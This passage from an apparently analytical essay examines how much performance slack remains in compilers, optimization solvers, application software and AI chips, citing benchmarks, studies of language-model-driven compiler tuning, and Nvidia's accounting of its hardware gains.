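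The gains were larger in a test with machine-generated code. In *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems*, da Silva, Leite and Pereira (2025) built a tool that generates programs of any chosen size by repeatedly applying rewriting rules. They compiled one of these programs with six versions of GCC released over nine years, from version 5 to version 14. At -O3, run time fell by about 27 percent, so the program ran 1.37 times as fast. Run time fell by 32 percent at -O1 and by 47 percent at -Og, a level meant for debugging. Compile time rose by about 42 percent. The -O3 result is close to Proebsting's figure, but it comes from a single artificial program that mostly manipulates arrays.

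In May 2026 *The Case For Compilers*, an article on the hardware site ServeTheHome, compared the LLVM 20 compiler with LLVM 22, which is about a year newer, on the new SPEC CPU 2026 benchmarks. Overall scores on three machines rose by 1.5 to 7.9 percent. Most individual programs barely changed, but one that computes on encrypted data ran 63 percent faster on an Intel chip, 90 percent faster on an AMD chip and 129 percent faster on an Nvidia chip. The testers could not tell which of LLVM's dozens of changes was responsible. A translation program ran 110 percent faster, but only on the Nvidia chip, probably because the old compiler had produced slow code for that chip.

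SPEC's overall score is a geometric mean, so a single program can move it. In a suite of 15 programs, one that becomes 2.29 times as fast raises the average by 2.29^(1/15) − 1, or 5.7 percent, even if the other 14 don't change. Outside the suite, Phoronix's *LLVM Clang 22 Compiler Performance Largely Unchanged Over Clang 21* (2026) reported similar speeds on various open-source programs for the two versions, which were half a year apart.

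| Test | Speedup | Years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proebsting's assumption | 4 | 36 | 3.9% |
| Scott, ordinary programs | 3.3 | 45 | 2.8% |
| Scott, scientific programs | 8.1 | 45 | 4.9% |
| Kapoulkine, hand-tuned library | 1.1 to 1.2 | 10.3 | 0.9% to 1.8% |
| da Silva and colleagues, generated program at -O3 | 1.37 | 9 | 3.6% |
| ServeTheHome, SPEC CPU 2026 | 1.015 to 1.079 | about 1 | 1.5% to 7.9% |

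Only the last three rows compare versions of the same compiler. They suggest gains of a few percent per year, mostly in a minority of programs.

### How much headroom remains

Some of the remaining gain needs only a different compiler setting. In *SPEC CPU 2026 Workload Analysis (FP Rate)* (2026), a program that solves Einstein's equations took 103.4 seconds when compiled with GCC 14 at -O3. Adding an option that lets the compiler use every instruction the machine's processor supports cut this to about 83 seconds. Publishers who ship one version of a program to many kinds of computer usually leave this option off, because the program could crash on older processors.

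A larger search is for the best order of optimization passes. Each pass changes the code that later passes see, so unrolling a loop before vectorizing it can give a different result from doing so afterward. The standard optimization levels apply one fixed sequence to every program. *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 74 LLVM passes and sequences of up to 107 passes, which allows about 10²⁰⁰ sequences of the full length.

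OpenTuner, an existing search program, ran 500 rounds of compiling and timing on each of 31 benchmark programs. The resulting code was on average 5.7 percent faster than -O3 on an Intel machine and 12.6 percent faster on a Raspberry Pi, a small computer with an ARM processor. The largest speedups were 1.64 times on the Intel machine and 2.76 times on the Pi, but eight programs on the Intel machine and five on the Pi were slower than at -O3. These average gains are efficiency slack because the search method is public, but they amount to only a few years of compiler progress at the rates above.

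Other researchers have found gains that no reordering of passes could reach. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (Wang, Chen and Wang, 2024) starts from a Linux function that turns a number, val, into two decimal digits, each stored in four bits. If q is val divided by 10, rounded down, the function computes 16q plus the remainder. The remainder is val − 10q, so the sum equals 6q + val. This form needs less work, and an analysis tool estimated it to be nearly four times faster on x86 processors. LLVM's engineers had tried every order of their passes without finding it. The compiler would first have to replace the remainder with the longer expression val − 10q, and optimization passes are designed never to make code slower.

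Wang and colleagues ran some compiler passes in reverse to produce slower versions of a program, then optimized each version normally. After three rounds, this gave smaller or faster code than GCC or LLVM at -O3 for more than half of 200 files taken from established programs. The compiler already contained every rule involved, but the gain went undiscovered until they published it because combining the rules this way took a new idea.

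### Language models as compiler engineers

Language models reduce the number of attempts the search needs. In Li and colleagues' system, a model reads the compiler's reports on optimizations it tried and rejected, proposes changes to the -O3 sequence, and revises them based on the program's running time. Three rounds on the same 31 programs gave average gains of 4.0 percent on the Intel machine and 10.9 percent on the Pi, most of what OpenTuner gained in 500 attempts. With three attempts, OpenTuner's code was 1 percent slower than -O3 on the Intel machine and 7.9 percent faster on the Pi. With further rounds, the model's average gain on the Intel machine peaked at 4.4 percent.

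Google researchers used a model to improve the compiler itself, so that one search for improvements could benefit many programs. In *Magellan*, Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini repeatedly rewrite the rule LLVM uses to decide whether to inline a function, keeping the versions that worked best. After a day and a half, the new rule made a search application 5.23 percent smaller than LLVM's own rule did. The new rule was 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, and relied on the fact that inlining a function used only once lets the compiler delete the original. It also shrank more than ten other Google programs by 8.79 percent on average, only slightly more than the 8.52 percent achieved by a neural network Google had trained about two years earlier.

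Improving speed was harder, because each candidate rule needs a full timing run and timings are noisy. Starting from nothing, one Gemini model stalled with code 2.4 percent slower than LLVM's, and a newer model also failed to beat LLVM after about a week. The newer model passed LLVM only when it started from the older model's best rule. LLVM's inlining rule was the product of decades of manual work, so these results show that some slack survives even in heavily studied code. They also suggest that little of it is easy to remove.

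### Why the gains stay uncollected

Compile time is the main limit on compiler optimization. Lopes and Regehr write that a compiler has very little time to solve "a collection of intractable search problems." Programmers rebuild their code many times a day and notice every extra minute. If a program takes ten minutes to build, a search that rebuilds it 500 times takes about 83 hours, not counting test runs, and the developers may have to repeat the search when the code changes.

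Waiting for faster hardware instead of running such searches also made more sense in 1998 than it does now. When hardware improved by 60 percent a year, it matched OpenTuner's 5.7 percent gain in about six weeks. At the recent rate of 3 percent a year for single processors, the same gain takes almost two years. Searches for smaller code can be much faster because they don't require timing the program. *Synergy-Guided Compiler Auto-Tuning of Nested LLVM Pass Pipelines* (2025) reports 13.62 percent fewer instructions than -Oz after about five seconds of search per program.

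The risk of generating wrong code also limits compiler improvements. An optimization must preserve a program's results in every case, including rare ones such as numerical overflow, and a mistake in a compiler can affect any program built with it. Lopes and Regehr note that LLVM's main peephole optimizer, some 30,000 lines long, was the buggiest file in LLVM when researchers tested the compiler with randomly generated programs.

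*Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could add rules to that optimizer. Four models attempted 19 missed optimizations that human developers had already fixed. In one, a program shifts the binary number 100 to the right by x places and keeps the last digit, which is 1 only when x is 2, so the compiler can test whether x equals 2 instead. The human fix also covered constants such as 15 and a second kind of shift, but OpenAI's coding agent handled a narrower set of cases. None of the models matched the human developers on both correctness and usefulness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced valid changes as often as humans did but sped up far fewer programs, while Gemini 3 Flash sped up about as many but made more errors. Stronger models have since replaced all four, so these results are weak evidence of what current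 models can do.

Many systems avoid the danger by restricting what the model may decide. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 studies of language models in compilers and names correctness and scaling to large programs as the main hurdles. It describes a model that only chooses among the compiler's existing options as the safest design. Li and colleagues' system works this way, and in the Google project the compiler checks that each inlining is legal before applying the new rule.

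In profile-guided optimization, a developer runs a program on typical inputs, records which parts run most, and recompiles it with that information. Da Silva and colleagues found that this often doubled the speed of their generated programs when later runs resembled the recorded one. When the inputs change, the optimized program is still correct but can be slower than the ordinary version, as happened with one large program. Companies that use the technique therefore have to keep their recordings up to date.

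The benefits of an optimization also go to many people who do not pay for it. If a new pass saves each of a million users $1 a year, it is worth $1 million a year, but no single user would pay an engineer $200,000 to write it. Makers of embedded processors often give the compiler away with the chip, so they earn nothing directly from improving it. In a 2001 paper on the economics of compilers, Arch Robison compared optimizations to poetry because "more are written than are actually published in commercial compilers" (abstract quoted in the 2005 blog post *Language Optimisations vs Domain-Specific Optimisations*). Many optimizations serve too few users to justify their cost in a general compiler, and custom compilers are too expensive to write. John Regehr, in *Compiler Optimizations are Awesome*, estimates that only a few thousand people work on compiler optimization, although almost everyone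 benefits. One reader replied that Google and Apple now pay for much of the work on LLVM and steer it toward their own programs.

Finally, software companies often value programmers' time above running speed. Proebsting suggested that researchers might do more good by making programmers more productive. The blog post that reprints his argument also presents "Yannis' law", which holds that programmer productivity doubles every six years. The evidence for the law is one textbook exercise that took a week or two in 1972 and an hour or two in 2003, a roughly 40-fold gain.

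The two aims overlap, because an optimizing compiler lets people write in convenient languages without losing all of the speed. Da Silva and colleagues timed the same program, written in V, a young language, under two compilers. With V's own code generator, which does little optimization, the program took about 3,200 seconds. When they translated it to C and compiled it with Clang, it took 270 seconds. Tests that recompile old C code miss this benefit, so they probably understate the value of compiler research.

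Programmers can also gain speed by rewriting the source code, which a compiler can do only in limited ways. Another reader of Regehr's post described a sample program from a 1982 book on efficient programming. The book's source-level changes still made the program 2.7 times faster than the original compiled with GCC at -O3, and rewriting it in assembly language doubled the speed again. The combined speedup of 5.4 times exceeds the factor of 4 that Proebsting credited to 36 years of compiler research.

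## Application programs and optimization solvers

Whether a company pays programmers to rewrite slow code depends largely on what its customers compare when they buy. People choose word processors, browsers and business applications mainly for their features. But buyers of optimization solvers, which airlines and power companies use to find the cheapest schedule or plan, compare running times. Both kinds of software ran on the same processors, but the results were very different.

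### Wirth's law

In 1995 the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth complained in *A Plea for Lean Software* that programs were growing much faster than their usefulness. Around 1970 a text editor could fit in 8,000 bytes of memory, and by 1995 editors required 100 times as much. Intel's processors had become 335 times as powerful between 1978 and 1993, and Wirth thought the new software would have been unusable without such gains. He quoted a half-joking rule, which he credited to Reiser, that "software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster." Programmers now call it Wirth's law. It is a complaint rather than a measurement, and Wirth wrote that nobody could prove or refute rules of this kind.

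Wirth blamed time pressure above all. The first product on the market usually beat a better design that came later, so engineers patched programs instead of simplifying them. Vendors added almost any feature users wanted, and every customer paid for all of them while using only a few. Complexity could even be profitable, because confused customers bought support contracts. The software companies he described competed hard on features and release dates, which added waste, whereas Leibenstein expected competition to reduce it.

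Wirth and his colleague Jürg Gutknecht had written an operating system called Oberon between 1986 and 1989 to show that software could be much smaller. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes. Some of the saving came from leaving pictures and icons out of the basic system. Stigler's objection applies here too, because a user who wanted them would not call their absence efficiency. *A 2024 Plea for Lean Software (with running code)* (2024) calls Wirth's article "exceptionally painful" to read today, because the programs that alarmed him needed only a few megabytes.

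### Programs that stopped speeding up by themselves

Software companies could ignore the waste in their programs while each new processor ran old programs faster. In *The Free Lunch Is Over*, Sutter (2004) warned that these automatic speedups were ending. Clock speeds had flattened around the start of 2003, as Dennard scaling broke down. If the earlier trend had continued, Intel would have been selling 10-gigahertz chips by early 2005, but it had just abandoned its plans for a 4-gigahertz chip. Manufacturers were adding cores instead, and the vast majority of applications at the time used only one. Sutter expected these applications to keep gaining a little from larger caches and almost nothing from other hardware improvements.

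How much a program can gain from extra cores depends on how much of its work programmers can split. If that share is p and the machine has n cores, the best possible speedup is

1 / ((1 − p) + p / n),

a formula known as Amdahl's law. With eight cores, a program that can split 95 percent of its work runs up to 5.9 times as fast. One that can split half runs at most 1.8 times as fast, and even with a million cores it could not quite double its speed.

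Programs whose work divides easily into separate pieces moved to many cores fairly quickly. A web server answers thousands of unrelated requests, and a 3D renderer can give each core its own part of the picture. Everyday interactive programs changed much less. Browsers still run most of a web page's JavaScript on one core, and Python's standard interpreter let only one thread execute Python code at a time until an experimental version lifted the limit in 2024. Splitting work also risks bugs in which two threads change the same data at once and the program fails only occasionally. Few companies would think that risk worthwhile for a word processor that spends most of its time waiting for the next keystroke.

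### Twenty years of solver progress

A refinery choosing how much of each fuel to make for the most profit faces a linear program (LP), because its profit and its use of limited crude oil and equipment are all sums of those quantities multiplied by constants. In a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as how many trucks to buy. Solvers usually begin by ignoring that requirement and solving the resulting LP. If the answer is 2.5 trucks, the solver creates two new problems, one with at most 2 trucks and one with at least 3, and solves each in the same way. It drops any problem that cannot lead to a better plan than the best whole-number plan found so far. The number of problems can still grow to millions, so most research on MILP looks for ways to keep it small.

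Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, separated the contributions of hardware and algorithms. To measure hardware, they ran an old solver, CPLEX 7, on an 870-megahertz Pentium III from around 2000 and on a desktop processor from about 2018. To measure algorithms, they ran solvers from 2000–2003 and from 2017–2020 on the newer machine. They used the fastest solver from each period for each problem, because which solver is fastest varies enormously between problems.

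| | LP | MILP |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup from hardware | about 20 | about 20 |
| Speedup from algorithms | about 9 | about 50 |
| Combined speedup | about 180 | about 1,000 |
| Algorithmic gain per year | 12% | 22% |
| Test problems that both generations solved within a day | 56 of 60 | 105 of 339 |

The hardware factor measures how much an unchanged program gained from newer machines, which is what remained of Sutter's free lunch. The 20-fold gain is considerable, but it would have exceeded 1,000-fold if single processors had kept improving by 50 percent a year, as they did before 2003. The algorithmic factor includes some hardware progress, because the new solvers could use eight cores and the old ones mostly used one. Even so, the algorithmic gain of 22 percent a year is several times the rate at which compilers improved.

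The average speedups leave out the most impressive result. Of 240 problems in a standard MILP collection, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day, even on the modern machine. The new solvers finished those 149 in an average of 104 seconds each. Koch and colleagues left them out because the speedup would depend on how they scored a failure. On the same collection, different time limits and penalties for unsolved problems produced speedups from 37-fold to more than 8,000-fold.

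Several biases affect the factor of 50. Solver companies tune their products on these public problems, which makes the new versions look better, and test collections overrepresent problems that people once found hard. FICO, which sells one of the solvers, also employed at least one member of the team. Earlier evidence had a similar weakness. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes 21 years of solver gains that outpaced Moore's law, but notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, a solver company, designed the benchmark and ran the analysis.

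Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, who had no such commercial interest, ran a test in a neighboring field in 2020. They tested SAT solvers, which look for a way to make a set of logical conditions true and which engineers use to check chip designs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarizes the experiment, which ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

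It is hard to tell how much of the solver gain came from known methods, partly because the companies do not publish what they change. The LP gains look more like the removal of slack. Koch and colleagues found little theoretical progress in LP, and credit better use of sparse data (tables that consist mostly of zeros), tuned subroutines and simplification of the problem before solving. MILP solvers gained more from new ideas, such as learning from each dead end in the search tree or recognizing that two branches are mirror images. These gains reinforce each other, since one simplification often makes another possible.

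Competition over speed has been unusually direct because public benchmarks show when a company's solver falls behind. *State-of-the Art in Numerical Optimization Software* describes benchmarks that Mittelmann began around 1998, which have covered 44 programs, 13 of them commercial. New rivals have kept arriving, including Cardinal Operations in 2019, Alibaba in 2020 and Huawei in 2021, and *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* reports that some of the new Chinese solvers already rank near the top. Customers care because the savings are large. *Progress in MINLP Solver Technology* (2022), a blog post from GAMS, which sells optimization software, puts them in the millions of dollars for many industries.

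Koch and colleagues nonetheless expect diminishing returns. Each new idea helps a smaller subset of problems, and more computing power would not make many of the hard ones solvable. Only 14 of their problems took the old solvers between two hours and a day, so a machine 12 times faster would have brought few more under two hours. Hardware and algorithms also no longer complement each other as they once did. Extra cores let a solver examine more branches at once, while better algorithms leave fewer branches to examine. The old solvers finished two of the 339 MILP problems without branching, and the new ones finished 25.

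### Progress across other algorithms

In 2010 a council of scientists that advises the American president wrote that, in many areas, better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, checked whether solvers were typical of algorithms in general. From 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers they collected 113 algorithm families, each a set of methods for the same exact problem, such as sorting a list.

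They counted an improvement only when a new method's worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input, n. Such improvements save more steps on larger inputs. If a family of algorithms moves from n² steps to n × log₂ n, the new method needs about 100 times fewer steps for a thousand items, 50,000 times fewer for a million, and 33 million times fewer for a billion.

| Input size | Median family's gain per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
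|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Families varied widely around the median. Nearly half improved little or not at all, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone replaced an impractically slow method with a practical one. Most gains came in rare, large jumps, whereas hardware improved smoothly. The pace has also slowed since the 1970s, when researchers improved 34 percent of the families then known. Sherry and Thompson suggest that it slowed because some methods are already the best possible and people have found the easier ideas, but they cannot say which matters more.

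Worst-case growth is a convenient measure, but it can overstate or understate progress. It ignores constant factors, so by this measure matrix multiplication has improved repeatedly since 1990 through discoveries that, as far as Sherry and Thompson know, nobody has ever implemented. They reconstructed the full step counts for 65 percent of the algorithm families and found that such cases are rare. For solvers, understatement is probably the larger error. A MILP can still take exponentially long in the worst case, so the measure would barely reflect the 50-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured on real problems. Sherry and Thompson's survey also tracks the best published method, not what programs use.

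### A new algorithm for linear programming

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, which theorists had sought for decades. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming*, includes it among that day's major results. A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Linear programming has had such methods since Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method. But the number of arithmetic operations in the ellipsoid method also grows with the number of bits needed to write down the data, as Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. In a strongly polynomial method, the number of operations depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

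Commercial solvers will not necessarily run faster as a result. They normally store every number in 64 bits, so they are seldom slowed by the length of the numbers, which is the only dependence the new guarantee removes. The guarantee also places no useful limit on the exponent in the running time. An algorithm that took n¹⁰ steps for n variables would qualify, but with 1,000 variables it would need 10³⁰ operations, or about 32,000 years on a machine that does a billion billion per second.

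The ellipsoid method is a discouraging precedent. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), nobody has made it perform well in practice, while versions of the older simplex method have produced astonishing results without the ellipsoid method's theoretical guarantee. Simplex walks from corner to corner of the region of allowed solutions. Huiberts notes that real simplex programs are "full of special tricks" missing from the textbook version, such as slightly shifting the limits of the problem. Similarly, Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that a new theoretical algorithm for SAT will never beat the method that practical solvers use.

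Theoretical work has improved solvers before, though. In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar published a polynomial algorithm for LP that led to the barrier methods in today's solvers. One LP with 29 million variables was unsuitable for simplex, and a barrier method first solved it in 2009 after 139 days. By about 2020, newer software on a larger machine took 16.5 hours. The new algorithm could inspire similar improvements, but until someone builds a version that beats existing solvers on real problems, those solvers have no slack relative to it.

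### Carmack's argument

In May 2025 John Carmack, the programmer behind the games Doom and Quake, considered what would happen if the world stopped making new processors. Slashdot's *Carmack* (2025) reports that he thought far more of the world than people imagine could run on outdated hardware if companies made optimization a priority, and that market pressure would make them do so. He mainly proposed taking products that consist of many small services in interpreted languages and rebuilding them as single programs compiled for the processor. Such services spend time passing messages to one another and, like the Python matrix program, run through an interpreter. He conceded that innovative products would become much rarer without cheap, plentiful computing.

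Readers gave examples that supported him. One found that a program for monitoring a backup battery had installed about 400 megabytes of software, including Java, Python and a JavaScript system. Another replied that the Linux version came in a package of under 5 megabytes, though without a graphical interface. A third recalled that volunteers adapted Doom to the Amiga after manufacturers stopped making the computers. The game was too slow to play at first, but the volunteers made it much faster over time because no better machine was coming.

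The objections are more about cost than feasibility. One reader guessed that most systems waste at least a factor of ten, but said hardware is often cheaper than the engineers who could recover it. Another answered that companies now rent their computers, and that fixing a single bottleneck can save $50,000 to $75,000 a year even at modest scale, so a few such fixes would pay for an engineer. Both can be right, depending on how many machines run the code. Some readers doubted that single large programs are easier to optimize, because their parts depend on one another in more ways. Several warned that too few programmers have the skill to write and maintain such software, and that money would not fix the shortage quickly.

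These objections limit the speed of the response more than its size. Without new chips, companies would have reason to reconsider the whole backlog of projects they had refused. If the guess of a factor of ten is right, removing all the waste would replace 3.3 doublings of hardware performance, or less than seven years of progress at one doubling every two years. At the recent rate of 3 percent a year for single processors, it would replace nearly eight decades of progress. Carmack's caveat suggests that some of the effort would be diverted from developing new products.

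### The memory shortage

In 1995 Wirth wrote that users usually responded to a program that had outgrown their computer by buying more memory. That became expensive in late 2025. Manufacturers shifted production toward AI data centers, and retail prices of common memory modules more than doubled within a few months. In December, Micron, one of the three largest producers, announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand. The shortage continued into 2026. It resembles a mild version of Carmack's scenario, except that people can expect it to end.

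Suppose a company that runs its own servers could save memory worth $1 million a year at normal prices, through a project that takes a year to complete. With a 10 percent discount rate and stable prices, the saving is worth about $9.0 million today. If memory prices triple permanently, it is worth $27.1 million. If they triple for two years and then return to normal, it is worth only $10.8 million, because the project is finished halfway through the shortage. The temporary tripling therefore raises the value of the work by about a fifth, which would change few decisions. A setting that an engineer can change in a day saves memory at the higher price for almost the whole two years, so a temporary shortage favors quick fixes over the rewriting that Carmack had in mind.

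Makers of desktop applications have even less incentive to save memory, because their customers pay for it. When memory prices rise, a program that uses 2 gigabytes costs its vendor nothing extra. The vendor loses sales only if customers notice the memory use and can switch to a program that needs less. If every rival's program uses as much, no vendor gains by being the first to use less. Companies that buy memory themselves, such as cloud providers and phone makers, are likely to react to higher prices sooner and more strongly.

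Managers may not calculate this way. If firms that expected the shortage to pass undertook major rewrites during it, that would favor Cyert and March's problem-driven search over rational delay. If companies mostly raised prices, shipped devices with less memory and waited, that would fit rational delay, but it would be little evidence of what they would do if hardware stopped improving for good.

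## AI chips and the gains from better design

After Dennard scaling failed, chip designers could still fit more transistors on each new chip, but switching all of them at full speed would have overheated it. Power became the limit, so a faster chip had to use less energy for each operation. Designers achieved this mainly through specialization, building chips for a narrow range of tasks and leaving out whatever those tasks do not need. Neural networks suited specialization because training and inference consist largely of matrix multiplication.

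### Where a processor's energy goes

A general-purpose processor uses almost none of its energy for arithmetic. It has to fetch and decode each instruction and collect the numbers involved, and it often starts work on a predicted next instruction that turns out to be wrong. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023) reports that an instruction on one ARM processor takes about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Adding two 16-bit integers accounts for 0.03 of those picojoules, and the other 99.99 percent is overhead.

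Graphics processors, or GPUs, from Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, have much simpler control circuits and do no prediction. Even so, fetching and decoding an instruction and its data takes about 30 picojoules, while one multiplication and addition of 16-bit numbers takes 1.5, so overhead is 95 percent of the total energy. Nvidia reduced that share by making each instruction do more. An instruction added around 2015 does four multiplications and four additions, cutting overhead to 83 percent. One from 2017 multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices. Its 128 operations take 110 picojoules, and overhead falls to 21 percent. In a lecture in Singapore, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, put the overhead in current GPUs at about 11 percent (Dally 2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

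Moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes about 4 picojoules, but reading one of them takes 5 picojoules from a small memory next to the arithmetic unit, about 50 from a large memory spread across the chip, and 640 from a separate memory chip. The blocked matrix program ran faster because it kept data in the cache, and AI chips save energy in a similar way, by keeping data near the arithmetic units.

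Google went further than Nvidia with its tensor processing unit, or TPU. According to *The Accelerator Wall* (Fuchs and Wentzlaff, 2019), Google designed it to avoid doubling its data centers for speech recognition alone, and it ran neural networks with 80 times the energy efficiency of ordinary processors. It multiplies 8-bit integers in a systolic array, a grid of units that pass numbers directly to their neighbors instead of sending them back to memory. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson, who later led the matrix study, had described such arrays in the late 1970s. Much of the TPU's gain therefore came from efficiency slack that nobody had found worth removing. Dally says a new GPU takes about 3,000 person-years to design, and an effort of that size is worthwhile only when many users need the same calculation.

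### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X chip of 2012 could do about 4 trillion operations per second, and its H100, a decade later, could do 4,000 trillion. Some call this trend Huang's law, after Nvidia's chief executive. Dally divided the gain into four factors in 2023, then extended the account to the Blackwell generation of 2024:

| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
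|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more work | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two pieces of silicon sold as one GPU | – | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 5,000 |

The factor of 13 is inferred from the other figures. Process improvements contributed little. Dally measured a threefold gain in performance per watt, less than the sevenfold gain suggested by the process names, which went from 28 nanometers to 4. The two figures differ partly because the names no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip. Dally admits that Nvidia "kind of cheated" by counting two pieces of silicon as one GPU.

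This is the vendor's own account, based on peak speeds. It counts a 4-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one and assumes that half the numbers in a model are zeros the chip can skip. Without the gains from formats and zeros, the thousandfold gain shrinks to about 31-fold, or 41 percent a year over ten years. An outside estimate comes from Rahman of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports that performance at a fixed 16-bit format grew by 36 percent a year, not counting the units that carry out matrix instructions. Even by these lower estimates, AI chips improved at about ten times the annual rate of single general-purpose processors, which now gain about 3 percent a year.

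### Gains that designers can make only once

Smaller number formats save so much energy because chips multiply numbers much like long multiplication on paper, where every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other. Two 32-bit numbers need 32 × 32 = 1,024 such steps, two 16-bit numbers need 256, and two 8-bit numbers need 64. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter, but it cuts the energy of moving a number only by half.

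Using fewer bits reduces accuracy, because a 4-bit format can represent only 16 different values. Suppose that most of a model's weights lie between −0.2 and 0.2 but a few reach −0.8 or 0.8. Spreading 16 values over the whole range leaves gaps of about 0.11. Treating every outlier as 0.2 or −0.2 shrinks the gaps to about 0.03, which improves accuracy overall despite the larger errors on the rare outliers. Nvidia also gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number. Dally says that choosing the cutoff well makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. These gains were undiscovered until Nvidia's researchers worked them out, beginning with a 2021 paper on the scale factors.

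Going from 4 bits to 1 takes only two halvings. If each made chips four times as fast, the two would give a 16-fold speedup, or four years of progress at Nvidia's old pace of one doubling a year. If each only doubled the speed, as the step from 8 bits to 4 did in Dally's totals, they would give a 4-fold speedup, or two years of progress. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), there is little or no room below today's formats. Dally, who knows of chips that Nvidia has not announced, expects to go well below 4 bits, but he grants that the next steps will be harder than the early ones.

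The remaining gains from larger instructions are even smaller. If overhead takes 11 percent of a GPU's energy, removing all of it would allow only about 12 percent more arithmetic for the same energy.

The gains from skipping zeros are harder to judge. In 2015 Dally and a co-author showed that a developer could delete most of the connections in a neural network, setting their weights to zero, without losing accuracy. He then spent years on designs that failed to exploit this, because irregular gaps disrupt the steady flow of numbers through a chip. The version that worked makes at least two of every four weights zero, so the amount of work is always predictable. Developers have to retrain the model after deleting the weights to get the advertised doubling in speed. Chips that handle more zeros could gain further.

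Better manufacturing can continue to help, but memory holds it back. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates the effect of moving an AI chip from a 12-nanometer process to a 3-nanometer one. In its model of a language model's workload, the chip spends 64 percent of its time limited by arithmetic, 26 percent limited by the speed of memory, and 10 percent on other delays. The new process makes the arithmetic 14.5 times faster and, on a middling assumption, the other delays 2.6 times shorter, but it does nothing for memory. The speedup is

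1 / (0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9,

far below the factor of 8 that Moore's law would suggest. The article also simulates a specialized 12-nanometer chip that outperforms Nvidia's 7- and 5-nanometer chips, which would leave a good deal of room for better design, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a working chip.

Nvidia has built a small test chip that does about 96 trillion operations per second per watt, against 9 trillion for the H100. This comparison overstates the test chip's advantage, because the chip uses 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and runs at a very low voltage. A commercial GPU also has to run models that nobody has designed yet, and Dally argues against giving up that flexibility for speed.

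New chips also bring new slack, because programmers need time to learn to use them. According to Dally, Nvidia had about a week to tune its software before the H100's first results were due in MLPerf, an independent benchmark. Six months later, software improvements alone had made the same hardware run 2.5 to 3 times faster.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, of Princeton University, tried to measure how much of the progress in specialized chips came from design and how much from better transistors. They used the datasheets of 1,612 general-purpose processors and 1,001 GPUs to fit a model that predicts a chip's potential from its manufacturing process, area, clock speed and power limit. They then divided each chip's actual gain by the gain the model predicted. They called this ratio the chip specialization return, and it equals 1 when better transistors account for the whole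 gain.

| Task and type of chip | Gain in performance | Specialization return | Projected further gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video decoding, custom chips | 64× | Below 1 for the fastest | 3 to 130× |
| Game graphics, GPUs | 13 to 16× | 1.0 to 1.6 | 1.4 to 2.5× |
| Bitcoin mining, custom chips | about 600× | about 2 | 2 to 20× |
| Image recognition, reconfigurable chips | 9 to 24× | Up to 6 | 2.1 to 3.4× |

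In the three older fields, nearly all the progress came from better transistors. Bitcoin miners gained a great deal when they switched from ordinary processors to custom chips, but design contributed little after that because mining repeats one fixed calculation, which can be laid out in silicon in only so many ways. Design helped more in image recognition because researchers were still changing the algorithms, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected those gains to level off as the field matured. They concluded that specialized chips would stop improving soon after transistors stopped shrinking.

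Fuchs and Wentzlaff's projections assumed that the 5-nanometer process, not yet on sale in 2019, would be the last to be developed. Manufacturers have since reached 3 nanometers. The forecast for neural networks also looks too low compared with GPUs, which they did not study for that task. Nvidia's best GPU of 2018 did 261 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and the 5-nanometer H100 does about 2,000 trillion without skipping zeros, almost eight times as many. Part of that gain comes from higher power use, since the H100 draws 700 watts and they assumed a limit of 150.

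Dally's figures do not refute the idea of a wall, because he credits manufacturing only with better performance per watt. Fuchs and Wentzlaff also credit it with the extra transistors that let designers add more arithmetic units, so their method would attribute some of Dally's design gains to manufacturing. What has happened to number formats and instruction overhead fits their general point that design gains are largest in a young field and then shrink.

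### Whether AMD made Intel faster

Nvidia made its gains with little competition, and by late 2025 its chips supplied about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. The older rivalry between Intel and AMD gives better evidence on whether competition speeds up chip design. Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied the two companies, which sold 95 percent of the processors in personal computers, in *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, using data from 1993 to 2004.

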